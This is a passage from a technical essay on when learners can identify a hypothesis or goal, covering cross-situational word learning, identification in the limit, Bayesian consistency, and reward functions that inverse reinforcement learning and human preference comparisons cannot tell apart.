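| Pictures per episode | Students | Single guess | Pursuit | Tracking every meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 54% | 71% | 96–98% |
| 3 | 76% | 63% | 84% | 97–98% |
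| 2 | 89% | 76% | 96% | 99% |

The models that track everything learn far better than people do, although, as the paper acknowledges, adding memory limits could lower their scores. An experiment by Koehne, Trueswell and Gleitman distinguishes the models more clearly. One meaning fitted all six uses of a word and another fitted only three, and the final test left out the meaning that fitted all six. People picked the other meaning more often than chance, even when it had been absent from the last three uses, but only if they had guessed it at least once before. A learner who kept only one guess at a time would have forgotten that meaning by then, while a learner who counted everything could have picked it without ever having guessed it.

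Pursuit also did well on recordings of mothers playing with infants. Stevens and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of learned meanings that are correct with the share of learnable words that the model learned. On recordings they had not used to tune the models, Pursuit scored 0.35, the two tracking models 0.33 and 0.32, and the single-guess model 0.06. In artificial data with three meanings in view and the target always present, one tracking model scored 0.71 and Pursuit 0.45. With 15 meanings in view and the target present 60% of the time, Pursuit scored 0.19 and that tracking model scored zero. Keeping fewer candidates can help in confusing scenes because a rare clear episode counts for more.

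The two sides may also be closer than their names suggest. In *Modeling Cross-Situational Word–Referent Learning* (2012), Yu and Smith argued that a model must specify what the learner takes in, how it updates its links, and how it chooses an answer. A simple counter that takes in a lot can produce similar answers to a sophisticated hypothesis tester that takes in little, so it is hard to tell them apart from answers alone. Holehouse and Blythe suggest that people may use a single strategy that looks like elimination in easy tasks and like guessing in hard ones. They also cite an experiment in which people kept track of which words and objects occurred together even when asked not to. Overall, the evidence suggests that people remember more than their latest guess but much less than a full record.

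### Fading memory and large vocabularies

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether such limits would stop someone from learning 60,000 words. Holehouse and Blythe calculated whether a learner could do it if their links between words and meanings faded over time. If the links last a few weeks, the learner can acquire that many words in 18 years from a typical amount of speech, as long as not too many meanings compete in each episode. A learner who hears less speech can compensate by assuming that no two words share a meaning.

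In their model, the link between a word and a meaning gains 1 in strength whenever the meaning comes to mind with the word. Suppose the link fades to 37% of its strength between one use of the word and the next. Even if the meaning comes to mind every time, the link then levels off at 1 + 0.37 + 0.14 + …, or about 1.58. If the learner dropped a rival meaning only when its link was 2 weaker than the target's, evenly spaced uses would never be enough. But words in the model come up at random times, and several uses close together can push the link higher, so the learner eventually succeeds, though rare words take much longer.

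### Where the guesses come from

A learner who keeps only one guess at a time can also succeed in the long run. Suppose a word has 12 possible meanings, and each use brings to mind the target and four of the others at random. Strict elimination then takes 7 uses to reach a 99% chance of success. A learner who keeps one guess and never forgets it needs 34, because only one new guess in five is right and a wrong guess may fit several uses before one rules it out.

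When infinitely many meanings come to mind, the learner can't choose among them with equal probability, so heuristics have to favour some. Let q be the probability that a new guess is the target. If the most plausible rival comes to mind 99 times in 100, a wrong guess lasts at most 100 episodes on average. The average wait for the target is at most about 100 × (1/q − 1) episodes, which is 900 if q is 1/10 and 100 if q is 1/2. Once the learner guesses the target, they keep it for good if it always comes to mind.

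This works even when all the rivals are equally plausible, in which case strict elimination never finishes. However, the learner can't tell that the search is over, because infinitely many rivals still fit. The learner also depends more on the heuristics, because more episodes won't help if the heuristics never generate the target.

A typical child says 20 to 25 words at 14 months but knows about 12,000 by age six. Trueswell and colleagues find it plausible that learning speeds up because children's guesses improve. As children learn more grammar and vocabulary, they would be better able to work out what a new word could mean, so more episodes would become informative. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

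Heuristics can also mislead. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes how infants attend to the most prominent object in view, which leads them to the right meaning only when the speaker is naming that object. Comparing situations can correct such mistakes, but it can introduce others. Medina and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people's guesses became vaguer as they saw many uses of one word in a row, because a meaning like "thing" fits almost any scene.

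A system that infers goals may likewise keep only a few candidates at a time. This can slow learning without preventing it, as long as the system keeps proposing the intended goal and doesn't discard it after one misleading episode. But if a household robot never considers that the woman at the desk wants room to unroll a map, it won't discover this no matter how often it watches her tidy.

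## When a learner can settle on one of infinitely many hypotheses

The word-learning theorem is one of several results about learners who face an infinite list of hypotheses. Computer scientists have studied when a learner can eventually name the right hypothesis, whatever order the evidence comes in, and statisticians have studied when a learner's probabilities eventually concentrate on it. Both groups found that the evidence must meet some conditions that no ranking of the hypotheses can replace.

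### Identification in the limit

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner could work out a language from examples of its sentences. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains his model. A language is a set of sentences, and the learner has a list of possible languages. Sentences of the target language arrive one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, but each appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner names a language. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it names the target every time. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

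The learner must do this for every language on the list, whatever order the sentences come in. If the list had only one language, the learner could name it without hearing any sentences.

We can likewise treat a word's meaning as the set of things it applies to. If there were an endless series of numbered rabbits, the possible meanings of "gavagai" might be "rabbit 1", "rabbit 1 or 2", "rabbit 1, 2 or 3" and so on. A learner who always guesses the narrowest meaning that fits the examples so far will be right once the highest-numbered rabbit in the target meaning has appeared.

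If "any rabbit" is added to the list of possible meanings, no learner can settle on the right meaning in every case. A speaker can use the word only for rabbit 1 until the learner guesses "rabbit 1", then bring in rabbit 2 and wait until the learner guesses "rabbit 1 or 2", and so on. If the learner never adopts the next meaning at some stage, it fails when that meaning is the target. If it always adopts the next one, the speaker eventually uses the word for every rabbit, as should happen when the word means "any rabbit", but the learner never settles on a guess.

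Gold proved that the same thing happens with any list that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. His result applies even to the regular languages, one of the simplest families computer scientists study.

Some cognitive scientists had suggested that children could avoid the problem by preferring certain hypotheses, or by treating the sentences they never hear as evidence. Johnson replies that the proof covers every possible learner, including those with such habits. A plausibility ranking therefore can't help either. An infinite list doesn't by itself prevent learning, because if no two languages on it share a sentence, a learner can identify the target from a single sentence.

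### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from positive examples alone. Each hypothesis L on the list must have a tell-tale, a finite set T of its own examples that no narrower hypothesis on the list covers. In symbols, T ⊆ L, and no L′ on the list satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

Rabbits 1, 2 and 3 form a tell-tale for the meaning "rabbit 1, 2 or 3". The meaning "any rabbit" has no tell-tale, because for every finite set of rabbits, the narrower meaning "one of rabbits 1 to n" also covers the whole set, where n is the highest number in it.

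*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a learner that picks the first hypothesis on a list that covers every example so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. Once the target's tell-tale has appeared, the learner never goes past the target, so it could only go wrong by settling for good on an earlier hypothesis. That hypothesis would have to cover all the target's examples, and the target would have to cover that hypothesis's tell-tale. By the definition of a tell-tale, the target then can't be narrower than the earlier hypothesis, so the two are the same.

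The condition is also necessary. For any successful learner and any target, there must be some finite run of examples after which no further examples of the target change the learner's guess. Otherwise a speaker could keep changing that guess forever. If a narrower hypothesis also fit that run, the learner would keep guessing the broader one even when the narrower one was the target.

When the learner is a computer program, tell-tales must exist and the program must also have a way to find them, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out.

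Researchers have since relaxed the goal. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a looser version of Angluin's condition for a learner that may offer several guesses at once. With the numbered rabbits, two guesses are enough: "any rabbit" and the narrowest numbered meaning that fits. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan relaxed the goal further in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Their learner only has to produce new sentences in the language, without ever naming it. They proved that this is always possible if each language is infinite and the list of languages is countable, meaning we can number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner may therefore be able to keep doing the right thing without ever knowing which hypothesis is true.

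### Negative evidence

Suppose the speaker also says which things are not gavagai, and every possible example eventually appears with its correct label. Gold's method is then to guess the first hypothesis on the list that fits all the labels so far. Only finitely many hypotheses come before the target, and the learner rejects each one when an example appears on which it disagrees with the target. This method works for any countable list of hypotheses. With the numbered rabbits, the learner guesses "any rabbit" until the speaker denies that some rabbit is gavagai, and then guesses that the word covers only the rabbits numbered below the lowest one denied so far.

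The order of the list acts as a ranking here, and any order works. Plausibility doesn't have to fall at any particular rate, because the learner only has to reject the hypotheses ranked above the target. The learner in the word-learning theorem has a harder task, because it must eliminate every rival to finish.

However, Gold's standard sets no limit on how many examples a learner may need. Whatever limit we choose in advance, a speaker could reach it using only examples on which two hypotheses agree. Johnson considers the standard a poor model of children because they learn a language within a few years, after an estimated 4.3 million sentences. He also finds it too strict, because it requires success even on bizarre sequences that no child would hear.

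Other evidence is less informative than a label. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who sees pairs of examples and is told that one example in each pair belongs to the target and the other doesn't, but not which is which. A hypothesis and its opposite fit the same pairs, so no number of pairs can distinguish them. A person who says which of two answers is better removes this ambiguity.

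Li and colleagues also allow some pairs to be false. A learner can tolerate any fixed number of false pairs, provided the hypotheses differ and overlap in enough places. But if the number may grow without limit, any two hypotheses can produce the same sequence of pairs, even if the number grows as slowly as log log n, where n is the number of pairs. At that rate, only a handful of the first million pairs can be false.

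The result concerns errors placed where they do the most damage. People often make mistakes, but if their errors are random and their rate is roughly known, the learner can allow for them by using probabilities.

### Bayesian learning over a list

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and revises it as evidence arrives, so each hypothesis must specify how probable each piece of evidence is. This changes Gold's problem because the absence of certain examples can now count as evidence. Suppose the speaker picks at random among the rabbits that the word covers. Any given rabbit from 1 to 10 then has a 1/10 chance of being picked if the word means "one of rabbits 1 to 10", and a 1/20 chance if it means "one of rabbits 1 to 20". Each such rabbit doubles the odds in favour of the narrower meaning, so ten of them, with none from 11 to 20, multiply the odds by 1,024.

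A theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives general conditions for a learner to settle on the target hypothesis. The list of hypotheses must be countable, the target must have a prior above zero, and no two hypotheses may make identical predictions. If the episodes are also independent and the target produces the evidence, the target's probability is certain to approach 1. The full list of rabbit meanings satisfies these conditions, as long as "any rabbit" also gives each rabbit a definite probability. This does not contradict Gold's proof, because his troublesome speaker does not choose rabbits at random.

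To see how quickly the target wins, call the target h\*, a rival h, and the pieces of evidence z₁, z₂ and so on. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence. Dividing one by the other gives the odds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds after t episodes) = ln(P(h\*) / P(h)) + ln(P(z₁ | h\*) / P(z₁ | h)) + … + ln(P(z_t | h\*) / P(z_t | h))

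When the target produces the evidence, each episode adds on average

D = Σ P(z | h\*) × ln(P(z | h\*) / P(z | h)),

where the sum runs over everything the learner might observe. This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses make the same predictions. On average, then,

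ln(odds after t episodes) = ln(prior odds) + t × D.

Suppose the target has a prior of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, and a rival has a prior of 1/2. The prior log-odds are −39 × ln 2, or about −27.0. Odds of 99 to 1 in the target's favour correspond to log-odds of 4.6, so the evidence must supply 31.6 nats. This takes about 630 episodes at 0.05 nats per episode. An episode supplies about 0.05 nats on average if the person's choice has a probability of 66% under the target and 50% under the rival.

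The average learner reaches those odds after 630 episodes. With choices of that kind, chance makes the log-odds vary a good deal, so 99% of learners reach them only after about 1,100 episodes. If the episodes carry no evidence, the rival stays ahead by 550 billion to 1 forever.

A poor prior delays the learner little compared with poor evidence. Halving the target's prior adds only 14 episodes to the wait, while halving the information per episode doubles it. Even a prior of 2^(−400) would raise the average wait only to about 5,600 episodes.

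The formula compares the target with one rival, but infinitely many rivals might together remain probable. The prior prevents this because it must sum to one, so the combined prior of all hypotheses beyond some point in the list can be made as small as we like by choosing a point far enough down. Evidence isn't expected to increase their odds against the target when the target is true, because the average of P(z | h) / P(z | h\*) is then the sum of P(z | h) over the possible observations, which is at most 1. For example, if these hypotheses have a combined prior of 2^(−60) and the target has a prior of 2^(−40), their expected combined odds against the target never exceed about one in a million. Only finitely many rivals remain, and the odds of each against the target fall at a steady rate.

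Plausibilities in the word-learning model can have an infinite sum, as in the earlier example of an almost flat power law, which couldn't serve as a prior. But a prior can help where elimination fails, such as when the ranking is flat. Suppose each rival has a 99% chance of coming to mind in each episode, and the learner weighs the surviving hypotheses by a prior. After t episodes, the expected combined weight of the surviving rivals is at most 0.99^t. If the target has a prior of 2^(−40), its weight is at least 100 times that expected weight after about 3,200 episodes.

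### Evidence that stops separating hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues give an example of two hypotheses that the evidence may never distinguish. Suppose a system learns from records of whether its actions caused harm. The first hypothesis is that the records show when harm happened, and the second is that they show only when someone recorded harm. While the recording works properly, both hypotheses predict the same records, so the records don't change their prior odds. If the recording breaks down, the records fit the second hypothesis better, and the system moves towards the wrong idea of harm.

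For such cases, they propose a system that keeps every theory that is probable enough compared with the theories ranked above it, rather than choosing one. The system rejects an action if the risk of harm is too high under any of these theories. In a simulated game, keeping many theories prevented most disasters but made the system reject almost every action.

A learner may never decide between hypotheses that make different predictions if the episodes become too much alike. Suppose the first episode provides 1 nat of evidence, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The total never exceeds 1.65 nats, so on average the odds on the true hypothesis improve by a factor of about five at most, however long the learner watches. When episodes are not independent, Bengio and colleagues can guarantee only that the true hypothesis's probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For example,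 there is at least a 99% chance that it never falls below a hundredth of its prior.

### Priors that fail

A countable list of hypotheses is a convenient case, but many goals involve a weight that could be any number between 0 and 1, and there are too many of these numbers to list. Each exact value then has a prior probability of zero, even if every range of values has a positive probability.

Joseph Doob proved the first general result in 1949. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states it for a learner who draws independent observations. If different hypotheses assign the evidence different probabilities, the learner's probabilities concentrate around the truth, except possibly when the truth lies in some set with a prior probability of zero. A target with a positive prior on a countable list can't belong to such a set, but a target among continuous weights can,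 and the theorem doesn't identify the values for which learning may fail.

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem applies to a particular truth. It requires the prior to give positive probability, for every ε above zero, to the set of hypotheses whose relative entropy from the truth is less than ε nats per episode. In general, it also requires statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from more distant hypotheses. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes the theorem as the basis of many modern results.

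David Freedman showed in 1963 why such a condition matters. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) notes that the learner in his example failed to converge on the truth even though the observations were only whole numbers. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) says that examples like this convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many unknowns, but argues that the examples showed only that a condition was missing.

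Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives a simpler case, based on a mistake he came across as a reviewer. A learner wants to know how some measurement is distributed. It starts with a guess H and treats the guess as worth α observations. After N real observations, its estimate is

(α × H + N × observed frequencies) / (α + N).

If α is fixed, the guess loses influence as N grows. But a learner that is unsure how much weight to give its guess may infer α from the data too. Under this model, exact repetitions should be common unless α is large. Precise measurements never repeat exactly, so the learner keeps raising its estimate of α. The outcome depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off at large values. If the prior has the tail of a normal curve, the learner reaches the truth. With an exponential prior, it settles on a mixture of the truth and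 its guess, and at a rate of 1 the guess keeps 32% of the weight forever. With the heavier tail of a Cauchy distribution, the learner returns entirely to its original guess.

All three priors allow for distributions arbitrarily close to the truth, so allowing for them does not guarantee that a learner will converge on the truth. The risk is smaller for a learner like the one Abbeel and Ng described, which only has to find a finite number of weights. If the prior density is positive everywhere and different weights lead to different behaviour, Doob's theorem guarantees convergence for almost every combination of weights. A learner that allows any reward function over infinitely many situations has no such guarantee.

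### When the truth is not on the list

All these results assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, or at least that some hypotheses come arbitrarily close to it. In 1966 Robert Berk showed that when this assumption fails, the learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which are the ones that predict the evidence best on average. Bengio and colleagues give a version for countable lists of hypotheses.

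Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the learner considers only 50% and 90%. Both hypotheses are wrong by 20 percentage points, but the relative entropy is about 0.08 nats per toss for the 50% hypothesis and 0.15 for the 90% hypothesis, which does worse because it gives tails only a 10% chance. The learner becomes more and more certain that the coin is fair, although it favours heads. Similarly, a learner with a wrong model of a person can become certain of a goal because the other goals fit the evidence even worse.

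The learner's growing certainty doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures only how much better one hypothesis predicts than the others on the list, and they may all predict badly. To notice the problem, the learner would have to compare its predictions with what happens. In the example, it could see that a coin it believes to be fair keeps landing heads 70% of the time.

### What a ranking can supply

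The table compares the conditions each approach needs. A ranking can limit the influence of hypotheses far down the list, but it can't add a missing target, make the episodes more varied or correct a false model of the evidence.

Whether a plausibility ranking can separate rival hypotheses depends on the kind of ranking. If the ranking is a prior, evidence doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses that make the same predictions. Plausibility in the word-learning model can separate such hypotheses, but it favours the right one only because of the model's assumption that the true meaning comes to mind more reliably than its rivals.

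| Condition | Eliminating meanings | Positive examples only | Positive and negative examples | Bayesian learning over a countable list | Can a ranking supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is on the list | The learner can think of the target | The target is on the list | The target is on the list | The target has a prior above zero | No |
| Rivals are separable | Each rival sometimes fails to come to mind | Each hypothesis has a finite tell-tale | Any two hypotheses disagree about some example | Each rival makes different predictions from the target | Plausibility can, but a prior cannot |
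| The tail is controlled | The residual plausibilities have a sum that goes to zero | Any order works | Any order works | The prior sums to one | Yes |
| Episodes are varied enough | No correlation between episodes lasts forever | Every positive example eventually appears | Every example eventually appears | Independent episodes are enough; otherwise the total information must keep growing | No |
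| The model of the evidence is right | The target comes to mind every time, or at least more often than any rival | Every example is genuine | Every label is correct | The target gives the evidence its true probabilities | No |

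## Goals that behaviour in one environment cannot tell apart

A learner can identify a person's goal only if the evidence rules out the alternatives. For goals expressed as reward functions, researchers have worked out which alternatives each kind of evidence cannot rule out. Most of their results assume the learner has unlimited evidence, full knowledge of the environment and a correct model of the person. Any alternative that can't be ruled out under these conditions can't be ruled out in practice either.

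### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose the woman's desk is either messy or tidy. She can tidy a messy desk or leave it, and she can keep a tidy desk tidy or mess it up. Tidying loses her 1 point because it takes effort, each step in which she keeps the desk tidy gains her 1 point, and the other two actions gain her nothing. With a discount rate of 0.9, a desk that stays tidy is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Tidying a messy desk and keeping it tidy is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 points, so her best policy is to tidy the desk and keep it that way.

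A reward of zero for every action fits this policy too, because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell suggested in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the learner choose the reward under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives. This criterion ranks candidate rewards that all fit the evidence equally well.

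Skalse and colleagues instead assume that the person takes every optimal action at least occasionally. If every action earned zero, the woman would sometimes mess up a tidy desk, so the zero reward no longer fits. Infinitely many others still do. To produce them, choose any number Ψ for each state, which will serve as the value of being in that state. Every action she takes must then earn

Ψ(current state) − γΨ(next state),

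and every action she avoids must earn less than this formula gives for it. If the next state is uncertain, the same rule applies to averages. Setting Ψ to zero for both states gives a goal under which tidying and keeping the desk tidy earn nothing, while the other two actions earn any negative amounts, such as −0.01 and −1,000. Someone with this goal gets nothing from a tidy desk and only wants to avoid a penalty, but she behaves in the same way.

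### Potential shaping

One way of changing a reward preserves the best policy in every environment. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and s′ the state that follows. For the desk, let the potential be 0 when it is messy and 10 when it is tidy.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
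| Tidy a messy desk | −1 | −1 + 9 − 0 = 8 |
| Leave a messy desk | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Keep a tidy desk tidy | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Mess up a tidy desk | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The original goal rewards having a tidy desk, and the shaped goal rewards tidying it. Someone with the shaped goal would still end up with fewer points by messing up the desk to tidy it again, because messing it up loses 10 points and tidying it afterwards earns only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

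Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. The following step subtracts what this step added, so over a long run only the potential of the starting state remains. All plans from the same starting point therefore gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to keep the same plans best unless we know more about the environment.

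The cancellation depends on the discount rate. If the rate fell to 0.4, a desk that stayed tidy would be worth only 1.67 points under the original goal, which would no longer justify the effort of tidying. Tidying would still earn 8 points under the shaped goal.

The woman's mistakes don't distinguish these two goals either. Suppose she chooses actions by a formula like Bradley and Terry's, with β equal to 1. Under the original goal, tidying a messy desk is worth 8 points and leaving it for one more step is worth 7.2, so she leaves it about 31% of the time. Keeping a tidy desk is worth 10 points and messing it up is worth 7.2, so she messes it up about 6% of the time. The shaped goal gives the same gaps of 0.8 and 2.8 points, so she would make each mistake just as often.

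### Rewards for outcomes the person can't control

In the earlier example of filing, a paper reached the tray 19 times in 20 and otherwise fell on the floor. If a paper scores 1 point in the tray and −1 on the floor, filing scores 0.9 points on average. The average is also 0.9 if a paper scores 0 in the tray and 18 on the floor. Someone with this second goal wants papers on the floor, but she would file exactly as often as someone with the first, because she can choose only whether to file, not where the paper lands.

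Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states without changing the average. It also covers rewards for outcomes that never happen. If papers in this office can't catch fire, the reward for a burning paper could be any number.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues test whether evidence suffices for a task by grouping reward functions that would produce identical evidence. The evidence suffices if the reward functions within each group serve the task equally well, for example by having the same optimal policies.

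The table gives their results for a learner who will use the reward in the environment where it was learned. "Noisy" means the person makes mistakes as the formula describes, with a known β.

| Evidence | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Everything except which actions are best in each state | Yes |
| Noisy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
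| Noisy comparisons of complete runs from the start | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential, and steps that never come up | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only impossible steps | Yes |
| Noise-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least the scale and impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the steps and which ones earn zero | Not always |

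If we ignore situations that never arise, the first four rows are ordered from the most ambiguous evidence to the least. The evidence in the fourth row is almost unambiguous because it includes comparisons between a single step and doing nothing, which has a return of zero. If β is 1 and the woman prefers filing a paper to doing nothing 73% of the time, the reward for filing is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. However, few data labellers see comparisons like that.

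The last row leaves more goals possible than the fourth because a judge who never errs reveals only the order of the options. A learner can work out that order from the frequencies of noisy choices, which also contain information that the order alone doesn't provide.

### How mistakes reveal the size of a difference

Suppose a person has three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 10 points. She can take the middle outcome or an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 points on average, so she should take it. If the outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, she should take the middle one. The outcomes rank the same in both cases, so a learner can't work out which choice is right from noise-free comparisons of them.

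Noisy comparisons can show how much more she values one outcome than another. With β equal to 1, she chooses the middle outcome over the worst about 73% of the time if it is worth 1 point more, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is worth 9 points more. A hundred comparisons would produce about 27 mistakes in the first case and probably none in the second. But large differences are hard to measure this way, because a gap of 9 points produces a mistake only about once in 8,100 comparisons, so the learner does better to compare options that are close in value.

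The person's mistakes help the learner here, much as failures to think of a rival do in word learning. But the learner will misjudge the gaps if the assumed formula is wrong.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice frequencies measure importance. Nearly everyone would prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets also usually contain just one comparison of any two answers, so the learner can't observe how often people choose each one.

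One paper proves that no method that uses only rankings of answers can always find the best chatbot. In its example, one version of a chatbot corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, while another improves two other answers by 0.2 points each. The second version wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall. If people instead state how much they would pay for each improvement, and each dollar represents the same amount of value, then enough responses identify the best version.

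Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such answers from five people. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on preferences. This suggests the amounts contain information beyond the order of preference, although the test favours a model trained on the same kind of answer. The payments were also hypothetical, so the amounts may differ from what people would actually pay.

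A learner can also recover the sizes without noise or money by asking about gambles. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 10. If the woman is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of the worst, the middle outcome is worth 1. If she is indifferent only when the chance of the best outcome is 90%, it is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues show that noise-free choices between all such gambles over complete runs determine the rewards except for their scale, potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and the rewards for steps that never occur.

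### Comparisons of chatbot answers

Comparisons of chatbot answers identify only the differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that when people compare only answers to the same request, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each request without changing the comparisons. Two summaries could score 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, and both pairs of scores would fit the same comparison. The comparisons are enough to choose the better summary, but not to determine whether the chatbot's summaries are better than its poems.

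*ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data don't determine how a poem's score relates to a recipe's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that human feedback can produce useful policies but warns against treating the learned reward as a measure of welfare.

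More ambiguity appears when the model also estimates how much people disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each answer's value varies between judgements, following a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Doubling every mean and standard deviation does not change the probability that people prefer one answer to another, so comparisons leave the scale undetermined as well as the zero point.

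Two fixed reference levels settle both. Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "good" means at least 1. For each level, the share of people who think an answer reaches it shows how many standard deviations the level lies from the answer's mean. Call these numbers z₁ and z₂. Then

standard deviation = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂), and mean = 0 + z₁ × standard deviation.

If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call a second answer acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is about 0.5 and z₂ is again 0. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more about the second answer.

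The method requires each level to mean the same thing for every answer. In experiments on four datasets, Fang and colleagues took the reference judgements from existing reward models and language models acting as judges. Their method improved on the alternatives they tested, but the scale it recovers is no more reliable than those judgements.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two options are incomparable. A passenger might say this about a fast but risky drive and a slow but safe one. In their model, a person's answer depends on the total difference in value between the options and on how unevenly that difference is spread across her objectives. Given sufficiently varied comparisons, the learner can always identify the total. With two objectives, it can also identify each of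 them, but it cannot tell which is which or how strongly they conflict.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many combinations of differences between two options fit the same behaviour. For example, one option might be 2 points better on speed and 1 point worse on both safety and comfort, or it might be 1.73 points better on one objective, 1.73 worse on a second and equal on the third. Both sets of differences add up to zero and have the same spread. This ambiguity matters if a system has to protect safety in particular, but not if it only has to maximise the total.

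### When ambiguity does harm

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that sorting rewards into groups gives only a yes-or-no answer. Two rewards may lead to different policies but differ so little that choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. They therefore measure how much the learner could lose by choosing the wrong reward.

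In the earlier gamble, suppose the learner knows only that the middle outcome is worth between 0 and 10 points. Either choice could then leave it 5 points worse off than the other. If more evidence narrows the range to between 4 and 7, taking the middle outcome loses at most 1 point, while gambling could lose 2. The learner still doesn't know which choice is better, but it can limit its possible loss to 1 point by taking the middle outcome.

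Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action with the smallest possible loss in this sense. Most existing methods instead pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much loss a mistake could cause. Even the safest choice can be too risky for a particular task, and the learner then needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Some people's behaviour leaves harmful ambiguity about their goals even if the environment never changes. The results so far assume that a person's concern for the future falls by the same factor with each step. Research on human behaviour suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, so a short delay matters a lot when a reward is near and very little when it is far off. Such a person may plan on Monday to clear her desk on Friday, then put it off when Friday comes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial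 Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that, in general, the behaviour of such people is not enough to identify even the correct optimal policy.

### When the surroundings change

The rival goal that values dropped papers is harmless as long as filing fails once in 20 attempts. But if filing fails half the time in another office, each attempt there will earn an average of 0 points under the true goal and 9 under the rival, so a robot with the rival goal would have a strong incentive to file there.

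Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action leads to the possible next states with different probabilities in two environments. For any number we choose, some reward fits all the behaviour in the first environment and gives the action that average reward in the second. We can do this for all such actions at once. Fitting a reward to behaviour in one environment therefore leaves it essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities differ.

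The proof solves two equations with two unknowns. Let x be the reward for the tray and y the reward for the floor, and suppose the failure rate rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. To make filing worth 100 points in the new office, we need

0.95x + 0.05y = 0.9 and 0.90x + 0.10y = 100.

The solution is x = −98.2 and y = 1,883.8. The theorem requires such extreme values because the two offices are so similar. If we knew that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, filing would have to be worth between 0.8 and about 0.905 points in the new office. But if filing always failed in the new office, it could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Limits on the size of rewards therefore narrow the possible values most when the change between offices is small.

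The theorem also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. If they can depend only on the current state and the action, the learner can't score the paper landing in the tray differently from it landing on the floor, so redistribution is impossible. But this restriction assumes that the person doesn't care where the paper lands, except for how it affects what she can do afterwards.

Even then, the learner may be wrong about a new environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, describes the rewards that fit a noisy person's behaviour in one environment, one for each choice of values for the states. For the woman's desk, one of these is the shaped reward, which gives 8 points for tidying and −10 for messing up. If a robot with this reward moves to an office where tidying fails half the time, it earns 8 points for every attempt, including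 failed ones, because the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

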